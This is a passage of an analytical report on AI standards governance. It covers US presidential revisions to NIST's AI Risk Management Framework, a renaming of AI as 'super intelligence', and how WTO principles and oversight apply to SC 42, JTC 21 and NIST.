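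In July 2025, *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House's AI strategy, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. One category of the 2023 text, Govern 3, calls on organisations to prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion when they manage AI risks. If NIST deletes that passage, the new version will no longer give companies a reason to check whether their risk teams are too uniform to notice a problem.

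The president's power over the framework has limits. The 2020 law that called for it requires NIST to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, including fairness and bias. NIST could therefore rewrite its passages on bias but could hardly drop the subject unless Congress changed the law. The law doesn't list misinformation, so the framework's treatment of it is less protected. The screening company would also remain subject to the federal law against age discrimination in employment, whatever NIST wrote.

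Courts are a weaker check in the United States than in Europe. Judges can normally review an agency's decision only if it is final and has legal consequences, and voluntary guidance seldom has legal consequences of its own. A company or charity that objects to a new definition can write to NIST, ask Congress to intervene or wait for the next election.

A supporter of the White House can reasonably argue that whether misinformation counts as an AI risk is partly a political question, and that an elected president has a better claim to answer it than NIST's staff or a committee of company engineers. Voters also know whom to blame for the answer. But a different president can reverse it, perhaps before companies have finished adapting. A developer that wrote the 2023 order's definition of a dual-use foundation model into a long contract was relying on an order that was revoked after 15 months.

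### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

The order of 29 September 2026 went further by renaming the whole field. By the next day, NIST had retitled its main web page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017), but the framework listed there was still called the "AI Risk Management Framework".

NIST used the new term in a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, released on 9 November. The draft focuses on "Agentic SI Systems", meaning systems that act with some independence. The 2025 edition used the term "AI systems". The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST intends the taxonomy to provide a common language for other standards and guides.

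A president can change the words that federal agencies use, but only Congress can amend a statute. The definition that Congress passed in 2020 still refers to artificial intelligence, and it covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Software that ranks job applications falls well within that definition, so it now counts as a super intelligence system if "super intelligence" simply replaces the older term.

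This conflicts with how most people in AI safety use the word. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized it as a name for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. If a developer promised never to release a "superintelligence" without outside review, the promise could cover a spam filter under the federal definition, whereas the older meaning would limit it to a hypothetical future system.

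The abbreviation "SI" causes a smaller problem, because NIST, the American authority on measurement, uses it in its other publications for the International System of Units.

Readers can replace "SI" with "AI" without changing how the draft classifies attacks, and NIST says the rest of its terminology follows the research literature. But a shared vocabulary is supposed to make such translation unnecessary. SC 42 and the AI Act still use "artificial intelligence", so a company that works in both the US and the EU now needs to document that the two terms mean the same thing.

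Renaming a NIST document could also complicate state law. The Texas defence cites the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile by its title, which includes the words "Artificial Intelligence". If NIST reissues the profile under a new name, a court would probably treat it as the next version or accept it as another recognised framework, but a defendant would still have to pay a lawyer to argue the point.

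NIST normally invites comments on a new definition before it adopts one. Requiring the White House to do the same before it changes a basic technical term would delay the change by a few months at most. It would also give engineers a chance to point out that the new term already has another meaning.

### The World Trade Organization's principles

No government directs SC 42, and no court supervises it. The nearest thing to an outside benchmark is a set of six principles for international standards, which a World Trade Organization (WTO) committee adopted in November 2000.

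| Principle | What it asks of a standards body | SC 42's record |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish the work programme, allow time for comments and publish the results promptly | Partly met: the list of projects is public, but the working drafts are not and most finished texts cost money |
| Openness | Admit bodies from all WTO members without discrimination | Mostly met: countries take part through their national members of ISO and IEC |
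| Impartiality and consensus | Favour no supplier, country or region, and try to reconcile opposing views | Met in its formal rules, but employees of large companies hold many of the leading positions |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to regulation, markets and new technology | Mixed: many companies use ISO/IEC 42001, but it did not suit the AI Act, and the vocabulary lags behind the technology |
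| Coherence | Avoid duplicating or contradicting other international standards | Mixed: ISO and IEC work together, but their documents still define "bias" in different ways |
| Development dimension | Help developing countries take part | Weak: several vote in the parent committee, but even India has trouble keeping experts |

The principles matter because WTO rules require governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. In 2012, the WTO's appeal judges applied the openness principle in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. They held that a definition from a regional agreement was not an international standard because countries could join the agreement only by invitation.

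SC 42 would probably pass that test, so a government that thought the EU should have accepted ISO/IEC 42001 could point to its status as an international standard. The EU could answer that the standard was inappropriate for the AI Act's aims because it lets companies assess risk against their own objectives. It could also argue that the trade rules on products don't cover every AI service.

A committee can follow all six principles and still exclude the people its standards affect. The openness principle concerns national bodies, so a committee satisfies it if Kenya's national body can join, even if no Kenyan consumer group can afford to attend. The principles exist mainly to prevent governments from using standards to favour their own industries, and SC 42 deserves credit for letting rival countries negotiate as formal equals. The principles do much less to ensure that a job applicant has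 any influence over what a company may do to her.

The European Commission nevertheless cited the WTO's transparency principle when Corporate Europe Observatory asked whether secret minutes and membership lists allowed enough democratic control over JTC 21. It said the committee's code of conduct includes the same principle. That code also discourages participants from revealing one another's employers, so its general commitment to transparency still allows a good deal of secrecy.

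### Comparing the kinds of control

The bodies differ most in who can overrule the drafters.

| Body | Who can overrule the drafters | What a rejected applicant can do |
|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | National bodies can vote a draft down, the Commission can refuse to cite it, and the Court can interpret it | Comment during the public enquiry, complain to the Ombudsman, or raise the standard in a national court case |
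| SC 42 | National bodies can vote against a draft or appeal within ISO and IEC | Try to persuade her national body |
| NIST | The Secretary of Commerce, the president and Congress | Comment on a draft, write to her representative, and vote |

An advantage of European control is that several institutions can catch a mistake and none can easily impose its own wording. The Commission can reject a text but doesn't draft it, and the Court can interpret a clause only when a case reaches it. But each check takes time, and responsibility is hard to trace. If a standard allows too much bias, the committee can cite the Commission's approval, and the Commission can cite the committee's expertise.

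Responsibility is much clearer in the United States, where it is public knowledge that the White House ordered the revision of the AI RMF. The weakness of this arrangement is that one office can quickly change a technical term for reasons unrelated to engineering. Congress could reduce this risk by writing the most important definitions into law, as it did in 2020 with "artificial intelligence", a definition that has outlasted two changes of president.

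SC 42's defenders can argue that it needs less supervision because nobody has to follow its standards. A company that dislikes ISO/IEC 42001 can ignore it, and a government that finds it too weak can write its own rules, as the EU did. A president also can't rename the committee's subject. This is a good defence while a standard remains voluntary, but it becomes weaker when large customers refuse to buy from suppliers without a certificate. It doesn't apply to a job applicant, who doesn't choose which standard the employer's software follows.
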